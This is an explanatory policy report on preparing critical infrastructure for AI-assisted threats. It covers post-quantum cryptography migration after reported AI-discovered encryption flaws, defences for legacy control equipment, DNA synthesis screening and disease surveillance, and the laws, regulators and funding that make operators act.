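Maintainers can often patch a programming error within weeks, but some weaknesses have no quick fix, such as a flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption method, a fault in a controller that has run a pump since 1998, or a shortage of vaccine factories. A government has to start work on these before anyone has confirmed the threat.

### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

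Most internet connections rely on public-key cryptography. It lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check digital signatures that show who sent a message or software update. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but governments have already started moving to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms that should withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers.

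A spy can record a hospital's encrypted traffic now and read it in 15 years if the encryption has been broken by then. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

#### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has left the switch too late. It has if

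x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch will take, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the current encryption.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years after sending it and needs seven years to switch to new encryption, and that someone will break its current encryption in 15 years. The last records sent under the old encryption, in year 7, must stay secret until year 27, but an attacker who copied them could read them in year 15, 12 years too soon. The records at risk span 12 years, from five years ago until the hospital finishes switching. Even an instant switch would leave the past five years of records exposed.

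The table applies the test to three invented cases.

| Data | Years it must stay secret | Years to switch | If the break comes in 15 years | If the break comes in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment details | 3 | 4 | 8 years to spare | 2 years late |
| Power station plans | 15 | 6 | 6 years late | 16 years late |
| Hospital records | 20 | 7 | 12 years late | 22 years late |

Nobody knows z, but the hospital doesn't need a precise figure. It should start now if there is a serious chance of a break within 27 years. The estimate matters more for the payment company, which can wait only if z is large enough.

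Digital signatures carry a different risk, because attackers can't forge them until they can break the signature scheme. The danger is to equipment that will still be in use by then. A pump controller, for example, may accept any update that carries its manufacturer's signature. If engineers can't change how it checks signatures, it will remain vulnerable to forged updates until they replace it.

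#### The weaknesses that AI found

An early public sign came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

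More serious news came on 5 December. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and are as old as the methods, so users will have to change algorithms instead of waiting for a patch.

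The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But they brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

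VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been discussing the subject since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

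This makes z harder to estimate. A quantum computer big enough to break RSA would be rare and expensive, and intelligence agencies might notice someone building it. But a spy can copy a mathematical method in minutes, and another laboratory can discover it independently, as two companies apparently did. If the method runs on ordinary computers, the notice period could end suddenly.

Outsiders do not know which algorithms are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main guesses. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspected an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves. He inferred this from the methods the NSA singled out in its guidance, so attackers can also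 use guidance meant to help operators set priorities to work out where to look.

#### How the NSA and the NCSC responded

On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told these owners to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

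These messages are consistent, though many readers found them contradictory. If a switch takes years, an owner who waits for an immediate threat will finish too late. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A country without such channels would have had to rely on the public statements.

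The NCSC called for urgent action but did not change its dates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* reports that organisations with high-value data should still aim to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031. The agency may have secret reasons to think this date is soon enough, but a finance director who sees an urgent warning next to an unchanged deadline will probably budget for the deadline.

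#### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team working closely with it to do any further research. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, made partly because officials feared China could steal the work, and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

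Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued that week against slowing such research. She supported careful disclosure, but pointed out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement, which announced no pause. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing the research, but her argument does not depend on it. Other developers are only months behind on cyber skills, so a pause at two companies might gain little time. It would also stop defenders from learning which algorithms to replace first.

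A pause would help more if theft were the most likely way for an adversary to get the method. But the companies can make theft harder without pausing, and they say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A reasonable compromise would be to let a small, well-guarded team keep looking for weaknesses but have it stop before building a practical attack.

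#### Comparing the official dates

The main American deadlines predate the December announcements. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. It covers the most important civilian federal systems and requires officials to propose a rule that would make certain contractors comply by the end of 2030. The order offers private infrastructure operators help with their plans, but it sets no deadline for them and provides no new money.

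In October, NIST published its timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography. It will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which means people may still use them but should accept the risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). An operator therefore can't gain time by choosing a longer RSA key. NIST will disallow these methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

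| Who set the date | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | New equipment for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| White House | The most important civilian federal systems | End of 2030 for agreeing keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| NIST | Users of its standards | Old methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |
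| NCSC | British organisations | Plans by 2028, high-priority upgrades by 2031, everything by 2035 |

NIST's timetable was outdated within six weeks. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable soon.

The gap between 2027 and 2035 exists partly because an AI company can change most of its own software, while a water company has to wait for the makers of its controllers, radios and billing system. Even so, every year the hospital in the earlier example waited would put another year of records at risk. It could use the 2035 date for its least sensitive systems and switch the connections that carry patient records as soon as its suppliers are ready.

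#### Switching without stopping the service

An operator can start on most of this work before it knows which algorithm is weak:

1. List every system that uses public-key cryptography, including products that contain it without advertising the fact. Executive Order 14412 gives CISA until about March 2027 to describe what a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product, should include.
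2. Rank the systems by how long their data must stay secret and whether it crosses public networks.
3. Ask each supplier for a date. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, show how many layers have to change, from network standards and software libraries to hardware.
4. Test the new method on a copy of the system, then introduce it in stages.
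5. Turn off the old method, because an attacker may otherwise be able to make two computers fall back on it.

During the change, an operator can use a hybrid, which combines an old and a new method so that an attacker must break both. This is sensible because new algorithms can fail too, as HAWK did. In late November, Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the research did not threaten cryptography in use, but a later result might.

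Operators should therefore be able to change algorithms again without replacing equipment, which is known as cryptographic agility. The NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also treats agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

Moving too fast is also risky. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Year 2000 upgrade without the years of planning and testing. A rushed switch would cost more and could take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the switch a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. That is good advice for most infrastructure operators, who should order the inventory this month and take the time to test each change.

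The early start has already been valuable for a reason few people foresaw. NIST began choosing post-quantum algorithms in 2016 because of quantum computers, and published its first finished standards in 2024. If it had waited for the AI discoveries of 2026 and then taken the same eight years, the standards would have arrived in 2034. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. In that case, operators would need to fall back on keys delivered by hand, which would be practical for only a few critical connections.

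### Protecting old control equipment

Operational technology runs electricity switches, sluice gates, dams, heating and refrigeration. Operators often keep it for 20 years or more, and they rarely patch it, for several reasons:

- Installing a patch usually means restarting the controller, which stops the process. A plant may have only one planned shutdown a year.
- The manufacturer may need to test the patch on the same arrangement of equipment, and an unapproved change could invalidate a safety certificate.
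- The manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business.
- Many old controllers obey any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Their designers assumed that only staff could reach the network, so a patch for one flaw leaves the basic weakness in place.

Operators therefore have to protect the equipment by changing what surrounds it. Two recent attacks show what this can achieve.

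Refrigeration units in French supermarkets came under attack in October 2026. The units were old and no longer received updates, so the supermarkets could not have patched them, but they could have taken them off the public internet and changed the default passwords. ABC News reports that the attacks also affected refrigeration in Britain, and that Horne criticised leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap". The attackers did not use AI, but with AI they could search for many more systems with the same weaknesses.

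The attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025 was more sophisticated, but it also relied on basic failings. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. They got into the farms through remote-access devices, some of which did not require a second login check, and found default passwords on control equipment. They then damaged the software of devices that connected the farms to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

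#### What works instead of patching

Removing internet connections is usually the quickest step. An operator can search the internet for its own equipment, as an attacker would, and within days disconnect whatever it finds. If a contractor needs remote access, staff can switch the connection on for that job and off afterwards.

**Separating networks** takes months. It is meant to stop an intruder who has broken into an office computer from reaching the controllers. A one-way link can send pump readings to the office while letting nothing back in. Separation fails if somebody carries malicious software across on a laptop or memory stick, so maintenance equipment needs checks too.

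**Manual operation** keeps a service going when staff can no longer trust the computers. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within hours. A utility that has removed its manual switches, or no longer has staff who know how to use them, could not restore power this way.

Staff numbers also limit how much a utility can run by hand. A water company with 40 pumping stations, where one crew can run two stations by hand, would need 60 crews to cover them all in three shifts a day. If it had only 12 crews, it could keep eight stations running, and it should choose them before an attack, starting with those that supply hospitals.

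**Spare parts** matter because an attacker can damage a device beyond remote repair. The operator then needs a replacement and an offline copy of the damaged device's settings. It also has to close the route the attacker used, or the replacement will be just as vulnerable. Large power transformers often take two to four years to arrive, so a company that orders one after an attack may have to manage without it for longer than most governments plan ahead.

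Sharing spares saves money, but AI could undermine the usual calculation of how many are needed. If each of 400 water companies has a 1 per cent chance per year of needing a set of controllers, and the failures are independent, ten shared sets will be enough in more than 99 per cent of years. But an attacker using AI could hit 50 companies in one night through the same flaw, and a shared store designed for accidents would run out almost immediately.

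#### Buying better equipment

Few companies can afford to replace every old controller at once, but changing what they buy costs little. A company that replaces a twentieth of its controllers each year could require every new one to check who sent a command, accept updates and support new cryptography. Each year it delays this rule, it replaces another 5 per cent of its controllers with ones that may stay vulnerable for 20 years. A regulator could write the rule once for a whole sector, which would also give manufacturers a reason to offer more secure products.

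### Preparing for AI-assisted biological threats

AI models can already help non-experts plan laboratory work, although someone still has to obtain the materials and carry it out. Governments can make dangerous materials harder to get, detect outbreaks sooner and prepare hospitals to cope, all without knowing which AI model an attacker might use.

#### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. An expert reviews anything suspicious. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which they founded in 2009.

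Government rules have been weaker than the companies' own efforts. A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

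These arrangements leave several gaps:

- A rule tied to public research money does not reach buyers who use private funds.
- Screening costs money, so a voluntary system gives an advantage to suppliers that skip it.
- One supplier may not know that another has refused the same customer. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a way for suppliers to share such information.
- Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site, so the rules need to cover the makers of those machines too.
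- Screening software needs regular updates. In a 2025 study in the journal *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that it missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They told the developers before publishing, and the updated software performed much better.

If suppliers with 80 per cent of sales screen their orders, a determined attacker will look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent, so market share overstates the protection that screening provides. Making screening a legal duty would therefore add more protection than improving the software of companies that already screen. If only one country imposed the duty, attackers could still order from foreign suppliers, so governments also need to agree on a common minimum standard.

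#### Disease surveillance

Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whether it began naturally, by accident or in an attack. Health agencies test patients and look for pathogens in sewage. Tests for a specific disease will miss an unfamiliar one, so some laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unusual.

A few days matter because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are an eighth as many cases. But early detection helps only if someone has the authority to act on an uncertain signal. A laboratory that finds an unknown virus in sewage needs to know whom to call that same day.

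Funding for disease surveillance is often insecure because the work produces few visible results between outbreaks. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the US wastewater monitoring system from about $125 million a year to $25 million. International warning systems also have gaps. New World Health Organization rules on reporting outbreaks took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them and left the organisation in January 2026.

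#### Stockpiles and vaccine factories

Hospitals need supplies that work against many diseases, because nobody can predict which one will come. Masks, gowns and ventilation would help against many airborne infections, whereas a drug may work against only one. Britain's stockpile before Covid-19 was designed for influenza and contained no gowns, according to the National Audit Office's 2020 investigation of protective equipment.

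If a hospital has 3,000 staff on duty each day and each uses four disposable masks, it would need 1.08 million masks for 90 days. If the masks last five years in storage, the hospital has to replace 216,000 a year. It can avoid much of the waste by using the oldest masks in ordinary work and storing new ones in their place. Reusable respirators take up less space and need fewer deliveries, but staff have to learn how to fit and clean them.

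Governments cannot stockpile a vaccine for an unknown disease. During Covid-19, the first widely tested vaccine received authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An international effort aims to cut this to 100 days, which will require factories, trained staff and trial sites to be in place when the outbreak begins. Governments could pay factories to make ordinary vaccines and switch production in an emergency, so that the staff keep their skills and the equipment stays in use.

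### Measures worth having whatever AI does

Some protections will be useful however fast AI improves. They are also easier to justify because they recover part of their cost even when there is no attack. Suppose a store of spare parts costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in an attack. If it had no other benefit, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 10 per cent for the store to be worth buying. If the spares also save £8 million by shortening ordinary breakdowns, that threshold falls to 2 per cent.

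| Measure | Benefit without an AI-assisted attack | When it can begin to help |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting controllers from the internet | Stops simple attacks like the one on refrigeration | Days |
| Practising manual operation | Keeps services running through computer failures | Weeks |
| Listing cryptography and making it easy to change | Prepares for quantum computers and for flaws in new algorithms | Months |
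| Keeping spare parts and offline settings | Shortens ordinary breakdowns | Months, or years for transformers |
| Disease surveillance | Detects natural outbreaks | Months |
| General protective equipment | Protects staff in any pandemic | Months |
| Better rules for buying equipment | Reduces later repair and upgrade costs | Gradually, as old equipment wears out |

DNA screening brings little everyday benefit, but it belongs on the list because it is cheap and would also hinder an expert attacker working without AI.

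Other measures are harder to justify in advance. Scrapping a control system halfway through its life, or buying large quantities of a drug for one engineered disease, would waste a lot of money if that threat never appeared. A government can instead pay for the design, reserve factory capacity and set a trigger for the rest. It should not wait for a trigger to adopt post-quantum cryptography. The threat from quantum computers justified the switch before AI found any weakness, and for data that must stay secret for decades, switching after a trigger would be too late.

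## Making sure operators act: legal duties and money

A government can identify the right protection years ahead and still find that nobody installs it. Most of the work falls to operators, and even an operator that believes the warning may have reasons to do nothing. It would pay the full cost of the protection, while other people would bear much of the loss from an attack. A regulator may limit what the operator can charge its customers. The operator may also have nobody who can do the work, or equipment so old that only replacing it would help.

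### Who pays and who loses

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how widely losses can spread. The company stopped production at its British factories for five weeks from 1 September. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies British cyber incidents, estimated the total cost at £1.9 billion. It expected the carmaker to bear just over half, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. Suppliers and others would therefore bear up to £950 million.

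Taxpayers took on some of the risk too, because the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, as RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* notes. The guarantee helped protect jobs, but directors who expect similar help have less reason to pay for security. A government could reduce this problem by announcing in advance that only companies meeting a basic security standard will qualify for help.

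A water company might bear a much smaller share of the loss than a carmaker does, because its customers cannot switch to another supplier. If a company bears a share s of the loss, a protection that costs C and would prevent a total loss of B pays for the company only when

p > C / (s × B)

where p is the probability of an attack. In the earlier example, separating pump controls from office networks was worth the cost to the country above a probability of 8.3 per cent. If the water companies bore only a tenth of the loss, it would pay for them only above 83 per cent. Their directors could believe a warning that put the chance at 40 per cent and still decide, on purely financial grounds, to do nothing.

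In November 2026, Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that leaders who had saved money on technology would have to explain why "lights aren't on", according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). In June, he had warned that operators who find old weaknesses too costly or difficult to repair now would certainly find them so during a war, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026).

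Many of the missing protections were cheap, such as changing the default passwords on supermarket refrigeration, and this supports Horne's criticism better than the losses do. Losses alone do not prove that operators spend too little, because a well-defended company can still suffer an attack.

Average losses can also mislead a finance director, because an operator that budgets for the average attack is poorly prepared for a severe one. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, published by the British technology department (DSIT), estimates that a significant attack costs a business almost £195,000 on average, or £14.7 billion a year across the country. Two security specialists could cost a company nearly £195,000 every year. But the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the economy almost 10,000 times the average. DIGIT reports that the consultancy KPMG estimated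 a week-long attack on the railways could cost up to £1.8 billion.

### Whom the laws bind and how fast they can change

Governments can ask operators to improve their cyber resilience voluntarily. *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Marks & Spencer, Microsoft UK and Vodafone were among the signatories of a British pledge in July 2026. A pledge needs no legislation, but the companies most willing to sign are probably not the ones that neglect security. A government needs legal powers to reach those that do.

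| Law | Whom it binds | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| US CISA directives | Civilian federal agencies | CISA can issue an order within days |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including water, energy and health | Slowly, because each country has to write changes into its own law |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of products with software or network connections | Slowly. The main duties apply from December 2027, three years after the law took effect |
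| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, larger IT contractors and critical suppliers | Ministers could change requirements after consultation and a vote in Parliament |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Those responsible for critical assets in 11 sectors | Ministers can make new rules, but operators may get a year or more to comply |

The fastest of these tools does not apply to private operators. A private hospital, for example, could legally ignore CISA's deadline for installing the October 2026 PHP patch. NIS2 covers many private operators and makes their managers responsible for approving security measures. EU countries had 21 months to put it into national law, but the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the October 2024 deadline.

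Australia combines slow general rules with emergency powers. During a serious incident, the government can order an operator to act and, as a last resort, have its signals intelligence agency intervene. These powers may limit the damage from an attack, but by the time the government can use them, it is too late to replace a vulnerable controller.

#### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

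Britain was still trying to update its law at the end of 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered amendments to the Bill on 24 November and that the House of Lords was due to take it up again on 7 December. Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reports that the legislation had by then been in development for more than five years.

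The Bill would update the 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. At present, operators have to report only incidents that significantly disrupt a service. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives the example of criminals who break into a hospital's systems and wait before locking them. Under the new rules, the hospital would have to report a potentially serious break-in within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours.

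The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* describes the strongest new tool, a power to order one operator to act. A minister could use it if a security breach, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. An operator that disobeyed could face a penalty of £17 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever was higher, and up to £100,000 a day if it continued. A minister could use the power to make a water company disconnect its pumps from the internet within days. It would be of little use for a ten-year replacement programme, because the government intends it for imminent or live threats. Ministers cannot use it until further regulations are in place.

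The Bill would let ministers update the general requirements through regulations, starting on the day it became law. The UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025) explains that since Britain left the EU, many changes have needed a new act of Parliament. Consultation and a parliamentary vote would still take time, so this power suits a new rule for buying equipment better than an emergency patch.

The government expects the Bill to cost less than £150 million a year, about 1 per cent of the £14.7 billion that cyberattacks are estimated to cost British businesses. But the Bill does not cover most businesses, so to pay for itself it would have to prevent a larger share of the losses at those it does cover. Martin reports that a House of Lords committee found the Bill's scope too limited and wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce it. Much of the public sector would remain outside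 it.

### Whether certification can keep up with AI

The Cyber Resilience Act instead regulates the products that operators buy. A manufacturer must assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and fix flaws that emerge during a support period. It must also show that the product complies before selling it, often through its own assessment. It has to repeat this compliance assessment only if it substantially modifies the product.

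Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI undermines this design. Suppose a manufacturer certifies a pump controller in January 2028, and in June a new AI model makes it easy to find a previously unknown flaw. The controller has not changed, so the manufacturer does not have to reassess it, even though it has become much easier to attack.

The argument identifies four assumptions behind the law:

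- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
- Attacks are rare and distinct enough for manufacturers to notice and report.
- Repairs can keep pace with the discovery of flaws.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law can still work if only the first assumption fails, because manufacturers can concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. If the other three fail, even a careful manufacturer's certificate will be little evidence of how safe the product is today.

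The main evidence is a dataset of 3,549 flaws paired with methods for exploiting them. The median time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures overstate the danger from a typical flaw, because attackers never exploit most flaws. If the figures are grouped by year of disclosure, the recent medians may also be too low, because slower exploits of those flaws have not appeared yet.

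The certificate was meant to provide only part of the protection. A manufacturer that learns of the flaw in June has to repair it whether or not the certificate remains valid. The assessment at the time of sale can also check things that do not go out of date quickly, such as whether the controller can accept updates. The problem is most serious for equipment that operators rarely patch, where a repair may exist for years before anyone installs it.

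Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous certification, in which an AI agent keeps testing and defending each product. In trials, such an agent cut the share of objectives that an AI attacker achieved from 79 to 14 per cent on a humanoid robot and from 75 to 8 per cent on a robot lawn mower. These were controlled tests, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops this kind of tool. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that attackers could target the defending agent itself and that small manufacturers would face extra costs. At a waterworks, an agent that wrongly blocked a command could also interrupt the water supply.

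#### The case for stable rules

Frequent rule changes also cause problems. If a regulator issued a new equipment standard every six months and gave operators 18 months to comply with each, operators would always be working towards three versions at once. Paperwork would take engineers' time away from repairs, and manufacturers might wait for the next version before designing anything. Operators that expect equipment to last 20 years need to know that it will still comply with the rules two years after they buy it.

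Many of the most useful rules do not depend on what the latest AI model can do. A controller should check who sent a command and accept security updates, whether the year is 2027 or 2037. But deadlines do depend on AI capabilities. Two weeks might be a reasonable time to install an urgent patch when attackers need a month to exploit a flaw, but not when they need a day.

A good law would therefore set the lasting duties and let a regulator change the deadlines and testing methods. The regulator could review these every year and whenever AISI or a similar body found that models had passed an agreed level of ability. It would reopen a product's certificate only if the new ability affected that type of product, so the maker of a simple pressure gauge would not have to repeat its tests every time a better model appeared.

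### Ways to pay for protection

An operator with a legal duty to act may still lack the money to comply. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, sets five-year limits on what companies can charge, and the current limits run to 2030. A company that discovers a weakness in 2026 that is expensive to fix may therefore struggle to raise the money before then. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has allowed network companies to ask for more cyber funding during a price period. It has also set aside some money that companies must either spend on cyber security or return to customers, so they cannot keep it as profit. Customers, including poor ones, still pay for the spending.

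Grants work better for operators whose customers cannot afford higher bills. The 2021 US infrastructure law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cyber security, and states had to pass at least 80 per cent on to local governments. A grant can pay for a new controller, but it is a poor way to fund a specialist who will still be needed after the money runs out. Grants can also reward neglect if the worst-protected operators get the most money. Governments can limit this by requiring every applicant to take cheap steps first, such as removing default passwords.

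Several small utilities or hospitals can also share a security team that none of them could afford alone. Such a service needs reliable funding. The American centre that shares threat information with state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging members. Sharing a supplier also means that one attack can disrupt every organisation that relies on it. In June 2024, an attack on one pathology supplier led to more than 11,000 postponed NHS appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

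Insurance spreads the cost of an attack and can encourage prevention if insurers charge better-protected customers less. But insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, so an insurer could run short of money if AI let an attacker hit many companies at once. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Governments may have to cover the largest losses, as Britain already does for terrorism, and could limit that cover to operators that meet a basic standard.

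Making software companies liable for harm would put some of the cost on those best able to prevent flaws. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so a patient injured by faulty software could seek compensation, but a water company could not recover lost revenue. The company would have to rely on its contract, which may limit what the supplier owes. Liability also does little for old equipment whose manufacturer has closed. The rules exempt free software developed outside a business, which is sensible because volunteers could not pay such claims and might stop maintaining widely used software.

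### A small water company's choice

Imagine a company that serves 15,000 households and can afford only one of three protections. The figures are invented:

- Each year, there is a 6 per cent chance of an attack that causes £10 million of harm. The company would bear £2 million of it.
- A security specialist costs £80,000 a year, starts after six months and cuts the risk by 20 per cent. One person cannot watch the network at night.
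- A shared service costs £50,000 a year, starts after six months and cuts the risk by 30 per cent. It has staff on duty all day and night.
- New control equipment costs £700,000, takes two years to install and then cuts the risk by 60 per cent. It lasts until year 20.

Without protection, the average loss is £600,000 a year in total, of which the company bears £120,000. The table shows the results over five years, without adjusting for inflation or interest.

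| Choice | Cost | Average loss avoided | Net result for everyone | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | £360,000 | £540,000 | Gain £180,000 | Lose £252,000 |
| Shared service | £225,000 | £810,000 | Gain £585,000 | Lose £63,000 |
| New equipment | £700,000 | £1,080,000 | Gain £380,000 | Lose £484,000 |

Every option benefits the public but loses money for the company, so without a legal duty or outside funding the company would probably choose none of them. The shared service comes closest to paying for itself. A £63,000 grant would cover the company's loss, or the company could fund the whole service by charging each household about £3.33 a year.

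Over 20 years, the ranking changes. The new equipment would produce a net public gain of about £5.8 million, compared with £2.5 million for the shared service. Even the company would profit from the equipment, but only after almost 12 years. A regulator that judged spending over a single five-year price period would miss most of this benefit.

The company should therefore join the shared service now and ask for money to replace the equipment in the next price period. The service would still be worthwhile with the new equipment in place, because it would prevent £72,000 of the remaining £240,000 average annual loss for £50,000.

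This result depends on the estimated chance of attack. Over five years, the shared service benefits the public if that chance is above about 1.7 per cent a year, while the threshold is about 4 per cent each for the specialist and the equipment. An operator that is unsure of the risk can start with the service and use what it learns to decide whether to add the other two.

### When nobody is fully responsible

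The environment department and the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversee an English water company's cyber security, while Ofwat controls its prices. The inspectorate could therefore demand an improvement that Ofwat has not allowed the company to charge for. The NCSC gives advice, AISI tests the AI models that might help an attacker, and local councils help to organise the response if the water supply fails.

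These delays add up when each body waits for another. Suppose the NCSC takes three weeks to turn an AISI result into a warning, the security regulator takes eight weeks to set a requirement, and the price regulator takes 20 weeks to approve the money. An engineer could not start work for 31 weeks. By then, an open-weight model might have the ability that prompted the warning. If the price regulator had already approved an emergency fund, the engineer could start after 11 weeks.

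A regulator whose legal powers are unclear may have to abandon its security requirements. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of public water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

Britain divides cyber regulation among 12 regulators because sectors use different technology. An energy regulator needs to understand turbines and substations, while a digital regulator deals mainly with ordinary IT. The government accepts that the results have been inconsistent and have left some sectors more vulnerable than others. A single regulator could apply the same standards everywhere, but it would have to rebuild the existing regulators' specialist knowledge.

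The Bill keeps the 12 regulators and gives ministers more ways to co-ordinate them. Ministers could set shared priorities, and regulators could exchange information more easily and recover the full cost of their work from the companies they regulate. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* describes a further power for ministers to direct regulators, partly in case new technology suddenly increases the threat. This power is the part of the Bill best suited to a jump in AI capability, because one order could apply to a whole sector. Its value will depend on whether the regulator has enough staff to check that companies comply.

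#### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

In the United States, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to recognise AI as a new critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading on its cyber security. The proposal, described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), covers AI models and their weights as well as chips and data centres. The group argues that other sectors increasingly depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several at once. It chose CISA because the agency already leads on eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross between them.

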